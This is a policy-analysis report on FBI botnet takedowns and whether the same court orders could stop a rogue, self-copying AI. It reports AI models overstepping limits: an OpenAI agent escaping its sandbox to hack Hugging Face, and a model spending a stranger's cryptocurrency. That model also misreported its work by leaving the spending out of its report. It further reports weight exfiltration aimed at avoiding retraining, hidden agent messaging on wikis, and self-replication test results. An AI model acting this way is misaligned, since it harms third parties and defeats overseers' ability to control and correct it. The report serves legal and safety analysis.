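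Kelihos had neither. Peterson explained in *Application for a Search Warrant* that about a tenth of the infected computers had public internet addresses and acted as relays. The rest were behind home or office routers, so nobody could contact them directly. They checked in with the relays at intervals to collect instructions and swap lists of other infected computers, up to 3,000 addresses at a time. Control was spread over the whole network, so seizing one server would have achieved little.

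Kelihos had backup domains somewhat like VPNFilter's. The Kelihos operators called them "Golden Parachute Domains", and at least three were in use in 2017. An infected computer tried them only when it could no longer reach any other infected computer, so seizing them alone would have caught only the few computers that had lost contact.

The FBI used the list-swapping instead. It planned to pose as part of the network and send out new lists and instructions that directed the infected computers to its own server, along with a filter that blocked them from contacting the relays. The list-swapping was still a kind of control point, because one method reached every machine, but the FBI first had to learn the network's private protocol.

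A single control point can also be out of an American judge's reach. The copies of PlugX that the FBI removed in 2024 all connected to one server, whose IP address the hackers had written into the software. French police had gained access to that server, and the FBI could send its delete commands only by working with them. A judge in Philadelphia could authorize the commands but had no obvious way to give the FBI control of the server.

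The control point must also be hard for the hackers to replace. CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after US seizes domains* (2026) reported the day after the announcement that the Iranian hackers had restored their site almost at once. Ari Ben Am, a researcher at a Washington think tank, told the outlet that the group had lost dozens of accounts and domains before without slowing down much. Readers can look for a website's new address, but a router infected with VPNFilter could look only in the places written into its software.

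### 4. The targets were known one by one and held still

The Exchange web shells stayed at fixed addresses for about a month or more, and the hackers had no automatic way to replace one that disappeared.

In the VPNFilter case, only the domain had to stay in place, because the FBI did not know where most of the routers were until the routers contacted the bureau's server. The hackers had moved the domain before, and McKeown noted that its name servers had changed from one company's to another's since registration. The warrant prevented another move by locking the domain at VeriSign.

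The set of computers infected with Kelihos kept changing. Peterson had seen more than 100,000 at times, and estimated between 25,000 and 100,000 when he applied for the warrant. No list could have stayed accurate for a day, so the warrant described its targets as computers that communicated with a Kelihos infection (real or simulated) run by the FBI or its private partners. Each warrant allowed only fourteen days. On 29 November 2017, 238 days after the first application, Peterson applied to the same judge for another warrant, although Levashov had been in custody in Spain since April.

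The PlugX operation was similar. By the middle of December 2024, the FBI had been sending the delete command to thousands of addresses at a steady rate for 111 days. It had to wait for each infected computer to be switched on and contact the server. Another complication, with the KV routers, was that a restart removed the malware but left the router open to a new infection.

Moving targets did not delay the first order much, as far as the papers show, because judges accepted a description of a method instead of a list of targets. But moving targets made the operation longer and gave the hackers time to respond. During the Flax Typhoon operation, somebody tried to stop the FBI by flooding the computers it was using with traffic. The attempt failed, but a quick, simultaneous deletion avoids this kind of resistance.

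### 5. The action was narrow and the FBI could test it

VeriSign's change to one record needed no test on a router, and a trial on one server was probably enough for the Exchange command.

The FBI asked for much more in the KV case. It wanted to delete the malware, stop the hackers' private connection through the router, block traffic to the computers that controlled the malware, and make any remaining malware communicate only with itself. Each step could have gone wrong on each model of router, which helps explain why the FBI tested so much more widely than it had for Exchange. According to the Justice Department, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a government-funded research centre, helped the FBI with testing and validation for the TP-Link routers in 2026.

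PlugX was easier because it had a built-in command that made it delete itself. The FBI only had to confirm that the command affected nothing else.

Testing probably explains some of why domain seizures take days and clean-ups take months. But clean-ups also tend to involve bigger networks, slower intelligence work and foreign partners, and no public document gives the number of days the FBI spent on tests. The Exchange operation suggests that a very simple command adds little delay.

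A narrow warrant also limits what the FBI can achieve. The Kelihos warrant let agents cut infected computers off from the botnet and record their addresses, but forbade them to take any content or block anyone's internet access. The malware stayed on the computers. The FBI planned to pass the addresses to internet providers, who could warn the owners.

### 6. Nobody opposed the request in court

Neither the hackers nor the owners of the machines had a chance to object before the judge signed. VeriSign could obey the order it received with almost no effort, and there is no sign that it objected.

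In a civil lawsuit like the one against Gameover Zeus, a judge can issue a temporary order after hearing only one side, but it normally lasts only about two weeks. For anything longer, the government has to notify the defendants and return for a hearing at which they can argue back. In principle, this makes an injunction slower to get than a warrant and more open to challenge.

In practice the difference was smaller, because criminals abroad rarely come to an American court to defend a botnet. For example, a grand jury in Michigan indicted Levashov in 2007, and prosecutors in Washington charged him in 2009 over an earlier botnet called Storm, but dropped the charges in 2014 because they could not get hold of him. A court could reach him only after his arrest in April 2017, and the first Kelihos warrant came before that.

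The hackers would therefore probably not have gone to court even if the government had notified them. A company with lawyers in the United States would be more likely to fight an order once it found out.

### 7. The threat could wait

The attackers behind VPNFilter could destroy routers but had not done so on a large scale. The Exchange web shells were more urgent, because criminals might have used them any day in March. Even so, the government could let owners clean up first and then deal with the web shells that remained. In both cases, the government had time for months of preparation.

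The government may have gained from waiting to disable Snake. Between 2015 and 2020 the FBI watched Russian operators take or try to take documents from the computers of two NATO governments, by way of infected machines in the United States. Disabling the software would have ended the theft, but the FBI would no longer have seen what Russia was stealing. Microsoft thought Volt Typhoon, the group behind the KV botnet, was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. That was alarming, but it left time for a careful operation.

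Waiting still did harm. Gootloader, the criminal malware that the FBI removed from over 100 servers in November 2026, had infected computers since 2018. The Justice Department counted at least 25,000 infections and 44 American victims of ransom attacks, who lost about $28.8 million. An earlier operation would have prevented some of those losses, but nobody can say how many, since the investigators may not have had the means to act sooner.

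The USAID e-mails were urgent, and the government responded in three days, the quickest response in the table. But the Justice Department admitted that the hackers might have installed other backdoors between the first infections and the seizure, so even three days may have been too slow for some of the victims.

### Necessary conditions and helpful ones

The published cases are a poor sample for deciding which conditions were necessary, because the government announces operations that worked, while applications that a judge turned down or prosecutors never finished usually stay sealed. The Houston refusal of 2013 is a rare exception. The conclusions below therefore rest on the few contrasts above and on how the law works.

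Evidence gathered beforehand (condition 2) looks necessary in every case. A judge cannot find probable cause without it, and even the three-day seizure depended on Microsoft's work and on a small, checkable set of facts. Some legal basis (condition 1) is also necessary, but it need not be one particular rule, as the Gameover Zeus lawsuit shows.

A control point (condition 3) seems necessary, though it need not be a server. Kelihos had no server whose loss would have stopped it, but the FBI found one method that worked on the whole network. Without such a method, agents would have to go from machine to machine, as they did with the eight Snake computers and the hundreds of Exchange servers. That would hardly work for half a million routers. The control point can be outside the United States if foreign police help. The French helped with PlugX, and without them an American order would have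 been much less useful.

Known, stationary targets (condition 4) helped but were not required, since judges issued the KV and PlugX warrants without a full list of targets. Narrow, tested action (condition 5) was also more a help than a requirement. A magistrate could lawfully sign a warrant for an untested command, though a careful judge might hesitate, and the FBI has its own reasons not to break hundreds of strangers' mail servers.

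The lack of an opponent (condition 6) may have been necessary for getting an order this quickly, though not for getting one at all. A determined opponent might have delayed the Exchange warrant by weeks, because it relied on an untested legal theory. The VPNFilter seizure rested on the plain words of a forfeiture statute and would probably have survived a challenge more easily.

The last condition, that the threat could wait, determined whether an order that took 14, 38, or 274 days was still useful when it came. It did not affect whether a judge could sign the order.

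## Whether a rogue AI would have a control point to seize

Three of the seven conditions concern the network the government wants to stop: it must have a control point, its machines must be known and stay put, and the action against it must be narrow enough to test. Whether a rogue AI would meet these conditions depends on what it needs to keep running. A rebooted VPNFilter router depended on an outside address the FBI could take over, but an AI model can work out its next step by itself, as long as it has a computer to run on.

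### What a copy needs in order to run

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mainly of weights, which are numbers that its developer sets during training and that are stored in large files. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI companies, keep the weights of their best models to themselves and sell access to the models over the internet. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download.

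A model's weights have to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, used Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The largest model they used has 122 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), takes up about 119 gigabytes, and ran on two data-centre chips that cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. A model with 27 billion parameters ran on a single older chip for $1 to $2 an hour. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, cited estimates of more than 5 trillion parameters for some of the leading companies' models. If those models take up as much space per parameter as Qwen, their weights alone would fill about sixty of the newer chips.

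Running the 27-billion-parameter model all month would cost roughly $700 to $1,450. A rogue AI would have to earn that money, steal it, or use a machine that somebody else pays for. OpenAI's models have already done the last two on a small scale. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, wrote that one of them had no funds for a coding task, spent cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report. The stranger probably lost little, because it was test cryptocurrency, which developers use to try out software and which normally has no market value.

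In the other example, from July 2026, an AI agent (a model connected to tools that let it run commands on a computer) used machines at Modal, a company that rents out computing power. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that a customer had left open a service through which anyone on the internet could run code (quoted in Willison, 2026). Bubna described the agent running code there, which takes much less computing power than hosting a copy of the model.

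Copies that work together also need somewhere to leave messages, but they do not need a domain of their own. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) describes AI agents, apparently OpenAI's, that used other people's websites as message boards. They made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built, and exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. The VPNFilter hackers similarly hid addresses in pictures on Photobucket. A court could order any one of these sites to delete the messages. But the AI agents did not depend on a particular site, and outside researchers kept finding more sites they had used.

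### Models that copied themselves in tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the separate skills that replication requires. According to Air and colleagues, the success rate in its evaluations rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. RepliBench, a 2025 test suite, covered four skills: obtaining resources, copying model weights out, setting them up on new computers and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. RepliBench did not require a model to do all the steps in a row.

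Air and colleagues, who published through the research group Palisade Research, did join the steps together. They gave an AI agent a single instruction to break into a particular server and install a working copy of a model there. They had built the server themselves, with one easy flaw and no defences, and counted a run as a success if the new copy answered a request. The models often refused the task, usually because it looked like unauthorized access, and the success rates that Air and colleagues emphasise leave those runs out.

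| Model that did the copying | Successes when it did not refuse | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI, March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
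| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The middle column better indicates what a criminal could do with an open-weight model, because further training can remove its refusals. Neither column measures how likely a model is to copy itself unprompted. The UK institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, but models have tried to copy themselves in experiments that gave them a reason to. In one, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, and it then tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials.

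In the Palisade tests, the Claude and GPT models could not install themselves because their developers hold the weights, so they installed the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead. An AI agent that runs on a commercial model would also have to install a different and probably weaker model, unless it first stole its own weights.

Air and colleagues also ran a chain of break-ins outside the laboratory set-up, on four machines they had rented in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one instruction to the 27-billion-parameter model on the first machine. It broke into the second and started a copy there, which did the same to the third, and so on. The last copy was running after 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help. Each copy had its own weights and the original instruction, so it no longer needed the machine it came from. This was a single successful demonstration.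 In a more controlled series with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19 percent on the first server to 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third.

The researchers had told the models which server to attack, and real servers seldom have login details where these did. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in practice would be finding servers that an AI agent can break into and that have suitable chips, which few machines on the open internet have. Their tests are good evidence that a model can install itself once it is inside a server with the right hardware, but much weaker evidence about how far it would spread.

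*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes an attempt at Anthropic to run a model without such servers. Zhou and Freeman split a 26-billion-parameter Google model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, according to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026). A token is a word or part of one, so an answer of a few paragraphs would take about twenty minutes.

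In a second test, Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and started an AI worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, on one of them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models managed individual steps but could not complete the sequence. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, small models' success at setting up a model rose from 45 percent to as much as 84 percent. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

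Gregory Kurtzer, the head of the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had launched the programs, told them to spread and left the target machines without a password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, in a post that Nolan quotes. Zhou and Freeman described the results as an upper bound and wrote that they did not yet have a full rogue replicator. Kurtzer is right that nobody has shown a small model spreading by itself across real household devices. But even if the worm never works outside a test, the TV boxes matter for control points, because no cloud company was running the model and so none could have switched it off.

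The smallest models are also unreliable. Saxton put a 1-billion-parameter model on the cheap computer that controls his lights and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to use. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

### An escape without a copy

The most serious real incident involved an OpenAI model and Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible, and it called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). According to *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026), an AI agent got out of an isolated test environment and onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face through previously unknown flaws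 to find the answers to a cybersecurity test.

Getting out and breaking in are hard parts of replication, and the AI agent did both against real defences. But it was looking for test answers, and the model presumably kept running on computers OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI could have stopped it without a court order once it knew what was happening.

In 2024 METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do, published an analysis of rogue replication, in which AI agents gain resources, multiply and avoid shutdown. According to PulseAugur's summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of such agents. METR still gave tests for this threat a lower priority than tests of general abilities such as adapting to new situations.

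METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It found that they could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against people trying to shut them down. Wiblin, who discussed the report on his podcast, attributed the motive to go rogue to training that rewards models for solving problems aggressively by any means they can find. The two assessments are compatible, because the first concerns AI agents that have already hidden themselves and the second concerns models that might try to. All four companies' models have had most of a year to improve since then, so the finding that they could not make rogue deployments highly robust may no longer hold.

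### Large models depend on few companies

Models with trillions of parameters have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. Even a stolen copy would need dozens of advanced chips working together, and only a limited number of companies rent those out. A rogue AI of this size would therefore depend on a company that could turn it off.

The US government has already acted through a company of this kind. In June 2026, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The order changed who could use the models anywhere in the world, much as one order to VeriSign had changed where toknowall.com led. It worked because Anthropic was running the models itself, and it would have had no effect on a copy that had already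 left Anthropic's control.

Smaller models remove this control point. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model did as well as GPT-5.4 in the Palisade tests and is small enough to run on the best consumer graphics cards. Its developer cannot recall it, because anyone may have downloaded the weights. Air and colleagues concluded that once such an AI agent leaves the computers it started on, "there is no single off switch". They also suggested that a larger model could avoid needing expensive chips by training a smaller model to imitate it or by switching to an existing smaller model.

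For now, size limits the danger, because the most capable models need a data centre and those small enough to run at home are slow or make mistakes. But the gap between them has narrowed quickly. Anthropic's own models went from 6 to 81 percent on the Palisade test in nine months, and the small Qwen model overtook the 2025 versions of Claude and GPT. A government that relied on chips as its control point would lose some of that control with each generation of small models.

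### Three hypothetical cases

| Case | Where the AI runs | What could be seized, and from whom | Would one tested command work everywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Machines rented from one US cloud company | The account, the machines and the stored weights, from the cloud company | No command needed, because the company can switch the machines off |
| B | Hacked servers in many US districts, all reporting to one fixed domain | The domain, from its registry, and then each copy, from the server it is on | Possibly, if the copies run the same software |
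| C | Rented and hacked machines in several countries, with no shared address or password | Individual machines, from each cloud company or owner, often through foreign police | No |

In case A, the cloud company would be a better control point than VeriSign was for VPNFilter, since it controls the machines and not just an address they look up. It could copy the disks for investigators and then stop the machines without knowing anything about the software on them. Cloud companies start and stop rented machines all the time, so nobody would have to test the method. The company's billing records would list every machine on the account.

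The harder task would be finding the right account. Cloud customers routinely transfer large model files and keep AI chips busy, so a rogue AI might look like any other customer. It might also have opened several accounts under different names. The order would reach only the copies still at that company. If one had moved elsewhere the day before, the government would face something more like case C.

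An AI agent that runs on a commercial model has an even better control point, because it has to contact the model's developer for every step it takes. If the developer closed the account, the agent would stop, no matter where its other files were stored. It could continue only with another account or a model of its own.

Case B looks most like VPNFilter. If the domain ended in .com, VeriSign could redirect it to an FBI server, which would record the address of each copy that contacted it. The seizure would mainly give the FBI this list of addresses, because the copies would already have their weights and instructions on the servers they had broken into. Losing the domain would stop them from sharing information and might confuse them, but it would not necessarily stop them from working.

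The FBI would then have to clean the listed servers, which would probably be harder than deleting the Exchange web shells. An AI that broke into a server might not leave a web shell whose password the FBI could learn. Air and colleagues also found that copies of the same model had different folders, start-up files and settings, because the AI agent set up each one afresh. A command that deleted a named file would miss many of them. A broader command, such as one that stopped any program running an AI model, could shut down the owner's work, since servers with suitable chips often belong to people who run AI models too.

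The FBI could also send the copies a shutdown instruction from the seized domain. This worked for PlugX because the malware responded to its built-in delete command in the same way every time. The FBI could test a command and rely on the result if the AI's copies used an ordinary program to check the domain and carry out fixed commands. A test would be much less reliable if the copies read messages from the domain and worked out what to do. In the Palisade tests, the larger Qwen model refused in 62 percent of runs against the first server, none against the second and 78 percent against a third group, where the wording of the task and the targets varied. Repeated tests on a captured copy would show the FBI only how often its message worked.

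Some copies would probably have a fallback that still worked after the seizure, as VPNFilter's routers did with their waiting mode. VPNFilter's hackers had to write theirs in advance, whereas AI copies might improvise. The AI agents that left messages on wikis "tried a variety of venues", Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the researchers who found them, told Nolan. It would be safer for the FBI to identify the servers quietly first, if it could, and then seize the domain and clean the servers at the same time.

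In case C no company controls more than its own machines. The Palisade chain was a small version of this, with four machines in four countries, rented from three companies, each with its own login details. An American order could have stopped the machine in the United States, but the copies in Finland and India could have kept running without it.

The copies in case C might not even share a private protocol like the one the FBI used against Kelihos. They could still have other things in common, and each offers a partial remedy:

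- If they spread through the same software flaw, a repair would stop new break-ins, though it would leave existing copies in place, as Microsoft's repair did with the web shells.
- If they download their weights from a public site, the site could remove the file. In most of the successful Palisade runs, however, the AI agent copied the weights directly from one machine to the next.
- If they pay for rented machines from the same account, a bank or payment company could freeze it, but this would not affect hacked machines.

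These measures would slow the network's growth, but investigators would still have to find the remaining copies one by one. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days, but to be hard to shut down. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes their advice to make devices harder for replicators to infect but also to prepare for "a world where they are here to stay".

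Vermeer, of the policy institute RAND, examined three ways a government could respond to something like case C, with a rogue AI that had spread around the world: a high-altitude nuclear explosion, whose electromagnetic pulse damages electronics over a wide area; a shutdown of the global internet; and specialised AI systems to act against the rogue one. He considered only actions that the United States could in theory take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He left out more local measures, such as switching off particular machines, so his list doesn't show that only extreme measures would be available. The first two would also do enormous harm to other computer users, which makes them a poor substitute for a control point.

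RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise had participants act as the president's most senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. In the second round, RAND told them that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack and were spreading through computer networks worldwide for unknown reasons. The participants had considered it essential to find out who was responsible so that they could decide how to deal with other countries. In case C, finding out could also help investigators trace the AI, because if they identified the model and where it escaped, its developer might have records of the machines it contacted first.

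How bad case C would be depends heavily on the size of the model. If every copy needs dozens of data-centre chips, the number of copies is limited, and the local police could approach the operator of each data centre. Case C would then amount to several versions of case A, some of them handled by foreign governments. If a copy can run on one graphics card in a private home, there may be thousands of copies, and the only person who can switch off a particular one may be a computer owner who does not know it is there.

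## Whether the same court orders could be issued against a rogue AI

A control point helps the FBI only if a judge may issue an order against it. The judges in the VPNFilter and Exchange cases did not need a named offender. McKeown wrote of "actor(s)" and the Exchange agent of "HAFNIUM actors". It is less clear whether a judge can issue a warrant when there is no criminal because the attacker is software that nobody directed.

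### An AI agent is not "whoever"

The offence in section 1030(a)(5) begins with the word "whoever". In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, had to decide whether that word could cover an AI agent. Amazon had sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. At the hearing Judge John Hinderaker said the 1986 hacking law was "not really built" to consider AI, according to a news report on Stockopedia. He also asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

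The court did not have to answer him. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the judges held that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They relied on a dictionary and on a definition of "whoever" in another part of the criminal code, which lists individuals, companies and other organisations. In their view, it was Perplexity's customers who accessed Amazon, through their own computers. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's reading might have exposed ordinary users of AI agents to prosecution.

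The court limited its decision to the meaning of "access" and to the facts before it. Perplexity's customers had sent the assistant to Amazon, but a rogue AI has no such user. The decision therefore leaves open who the offender would be in a rogue AI's case, although its reasoning suggests that it could not be the AI.

The FBI could describe a rogue AI's files as tools of a crime, as it did with the web shells, but it would still need a person who had used them.

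### Developers, users and thieves

Someone who deliberately released a self-spreading AI would be the easiest person to charge. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers and did damage without further instructions from him. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. Someone who stole a model's weights and released the model would be in much the same position.

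Users are harder to charge if they didn't tell the AI agent to hack. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, considers three situations. If a user tells an agent to hack, the user is the criminal. If the user gives vague instructions to an agent known for its hacking skills, the outcome may depend on whether the user could have foreseen the break-in, and courts can treat people who deliberately avoid learning the facts as if they knew them. If the agent does something that neither its developer nor its user could have expected, prosecutors would struggle to prove intent. When the advisory was published, no court had decided a criminal case about AI agents that hacked on their own.

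The Hugging Face break-in comes close to the third situation. OpenAI had weakened its models' safeguards for the test, and the models escaped through the one link to the outside that it had left. Anthropic then found that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, because a configuration mistake had left the tests connected to the internet. Nobody at either company seems to have chosen the victims.

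Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company in OpenAI's position could still face charges under form (B) of the offence, which covers damage caused recklessly. They think a company that switches off safeguards and leaves a link to the internet might be ignoring a known risk. But form (B) still requires an intentional break-in, and a company that believed its models could not get out did not intend them to enter Hugging Face. The other two forms also require intent. The theory would work better against a company that knew its models were breaking into other people's systems and let them continue.

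Prosecutors who charge a company also have to find a guilty state of mind among its employees. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* takes the strict view that a company's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. *Operational Agency* (2026) relies on a looser doctrine, under which a court can combine what several employees did and knew. The paper proposes treating an AI's goals as evidence of what the people behind it wanted. For example, if developers reward a model for getting around copyright protection, a court could infer that they meant it to infringe. This approach seems sensible when a model has a harmful goal, but it would not help prosecutors much with OpenAI's models, which were looking for the answers to a test.

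*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) surveys larger changes, such as a wider definition of intent, legal personhood for AI agents, and a duty on developers to make sure their agents obey the law. Personhood would solve the problem of "whoever" directly, but it would raise many others, including what it would mean to punish an AI. A duty on developers seems more practical, because if breaking it were a crime, the government could point to an offence even when nobody had ordered the attack.

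Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the order also covers identity fraud and wire fraud. The order creates no new offence, and it concerns people who use AI agents, so it does not help with an AI that nobody is using.

### What an FBI agent could swear

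To get a warrant, the FBI needs probable cause that somebody committed a crime, but not proof of who did it. The Hugging Face break-in shows how the case for probable cause could change within a week.

When Hugging Face announced the attack, it said an AI agent was responsible but that it did not know which model the agent used, according to Willison. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not notice its own model's part in the attack until after the FBI had heard about it. An FBI agent applying for a warrant at that point could honestly have sworn that a person had probably launched the attack, because hackers had given the instructions in the AI-run attacks reported over the previous year.

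OpenAI took responsibility five days later. After that, an affidavit would have been harder to justify and also unnecessary, because OpenAI could stop the models itself.

The gap would matter if a developer reported that a model had escaped and was copying itself onto other people's machines. The more convincingly the developer showed that nobody had intended this, the weaker the case that a crime had occurred. The FBI could not just leave the report out of the affidavit, because a court can invalidate a warrant if an agent misled the judge about something important.

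The government would still have some good arguments. The botnet part of the remote-search rule requires an investigation of a violation, and agents can investigate before they know whether anyone is guilty. The rule also requires damaged computers, but it does not specify who must have damaged them. A judge could therefore let agents search the copies of the AI for evidence of who had launched them. Deleting the copies would be harder to justify, because the government's own theory is that a file can be seized as a tool or evidence of a crime.

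A magistrate judge hearing only the government's side, and reading that an AI is spreading through strangers' servers, would probably sign the warrant anyway, because the chance that a person had launched or helped it would usually be high enough. But a careful judge could refuse. The FBI would not need a warrant to search servers whose owners consented, though asking hundreds of owners takes time.

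### Whose property the government would forfeit

McKeown used criminal forfeiture to seize toknowall.com, which fits a rogue AI less well than a search warrant does. Under section 1030(i), a court takes only the convicted person's interest in the property. The hackers behind VPNFilter had registered the domain, so any of them who went on trial could have lost it. If an AI registered a domain under an invented name, there might be no human whose interest a court could take.

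This may not matter much for the first step, because Lenihan did not need to know who might be convicted. A judge in a rogue AI case could reason the same way if there were a fair chance of a human offender. But if prosecutors never charged anyone, the government would later need another reason to keep the domain.

One alternative is civil forfeiture, in which the government sues the property itself. The Congressional Research Service says it is available for certain property that somebody used in, or gained from, various crimes. There must still have been a crime, even though nobody has to be convicted of it.

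### Rented machines and hidden ones

The botnet part of the remote-search rule would cover servers that an AI had broken into, if they were in at least five districts, but not machines it had rented. Cloud companies let customers run programs on the computers they rent, so an AI does not damage them by running a program there, even a copy of itself. Paying with a stolen card might be fraud, but the machine would still work as its owner intended.

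Part (A) of the rule applies to computers whose location someone has concealed. It covers any crime and sets no minimum number of districts. Edgar gives the Tor browser and virtual private networks as examples. A copy of a rogue AI that communicated only through Tor could qualify, even on a rented machine. A copy whose internet address could be traced directly to an American data centre would not, because nobody would have hidden its location.

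The FBI would also need a way to reach a computer it could not find. It might take over a site where an AI's copies left messages for each other and send the copies software, as it did to visitors of Playpen. This would work only if the copies ran the software.

For most rented machines, the simplest order would be a warrant to the cloud company under the Stored Communications Act, which prosecutors used in 2023 to get customer information about the servers behind the Qakbot botnet. The warrant could give the FBI the account records and the contents of the disks, but it wouldn't compel the company to switch anything off. The company would have to do that voluntarily, or agents would need an ordinary warrant from a judge in the data centre's district to seize the storage. Most companies would probably close the account once the FBI told them what was running on it.

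### Describing copies that move

The KV and PlugX warrants gave a method for identifying the target computers instead of listing them. In case B, the government could copy the PlugX wording and ask to search any American computer that contacted the AI's domain. In case C, the copies might have no domain or private protocol in common, so the description would have to be based on the AI itself.

A file's hash, a long number that a computer calculates from the file's contents, would be a poor way to identify the computers running a rogue AI. McKeown used hashes to identify the two VPNFilter samples in his affidavit, but many people run open-weight models for ordinary purposes, and the weights on their computers would have the same hash as a rogue copy's. A warrant for every computer that held the file would cover thousands of innocent users and come much closer to the general warrants that Edgar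 fears. A hash would also miss any copy that had changed its weights even slightly.

A stolen commercial model would be easier to describe in a court order, because nobody outside the company should have its weights. For an open-weight model, the FBI would also have to describe something that set the rogue copies apart, such as attacking other servers through a particular flaw or carrying the same original instruction. Agents could often check this only after getting into the machine.

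The table applies these answers to the three cases in the previous section. Every order in it also depends on a fair probability that some person committed a crime.

| Case | Instrument | Addressee | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: machines rented from one US cloud company | Stored Communications Act warrant, followed by closure of the account | The cloud company | The warrant compels disclosure but not a shutdown |
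| B: hacked US servers that report to one domain | Forfeiture warrant for the domain and a remote-search warrant for the servers | The registry for the domain, and FBI agents for the servers | Forfeiture needs someone to convict in the end |
| C: rented and hacked machines in several countries | A separate warrant for each US cloud company, remote-search warrants for other US machines, and requests to foreign police | Many companies and governments | No single description fits every copy, and US warrants do not cover hacked machines abroad |

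### Machines outside the United States

The KV botnet was worldwide, but the FBI cleaned only its American routers. Edgar warns that machines left infected after such an operation may allow a botnet to form again. An AI that can copy itself would make this problem worse, since one surviving copy abroad could break back into the machines the FBI had just cleaned.

American orders reach further when an American company controls the machines. Microsoft spent more than four years fighting a 2013 warrant for e-mails it stored in Ireland, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court. In 2018 Congress settled the matter with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control wherever they store it. A US warrant could therefore get the data of a copy running on an American cloud company's computers in Finland, but not of a copy on a Finnish company's server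 or a hacked computer in a Finnish home.

Seizing domains has a similar limit, because foreign registries run many domain endings, including most country ones. If an AI registered its domains abroad, American judges would have no one they could order to hand them over.

The FBI would then depend on foreign police, as it did on the French for PlugX. Foreign police need powers under their own law, which may have the same gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* points out that Britain's computer-misuse law dates from 1990, and that lawmakers may have to decide whether carelessly or recklessly releasing a harmful system should be an offence. Until they do, British police might also have to look for a person who intended the break-in.

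### Proposals for new powers

An injunction avoids some of these difficulties because it does not require a prosecution. In 2014 the Justice Department used two statutes against Gameover Zeus. Section 1345 of title 18 lets a court stop fraud, and the other statute lets it stop illegal interception of messages. Both suited a network that stole bank logins, but they would be harder to apply to a botnet that only hid its operators' location. Section 1345, as published by the U.S. Government Publishing Office, applies when "a person" is breaking or about to break one of the laws it lists, and the hacking statute is not among them.

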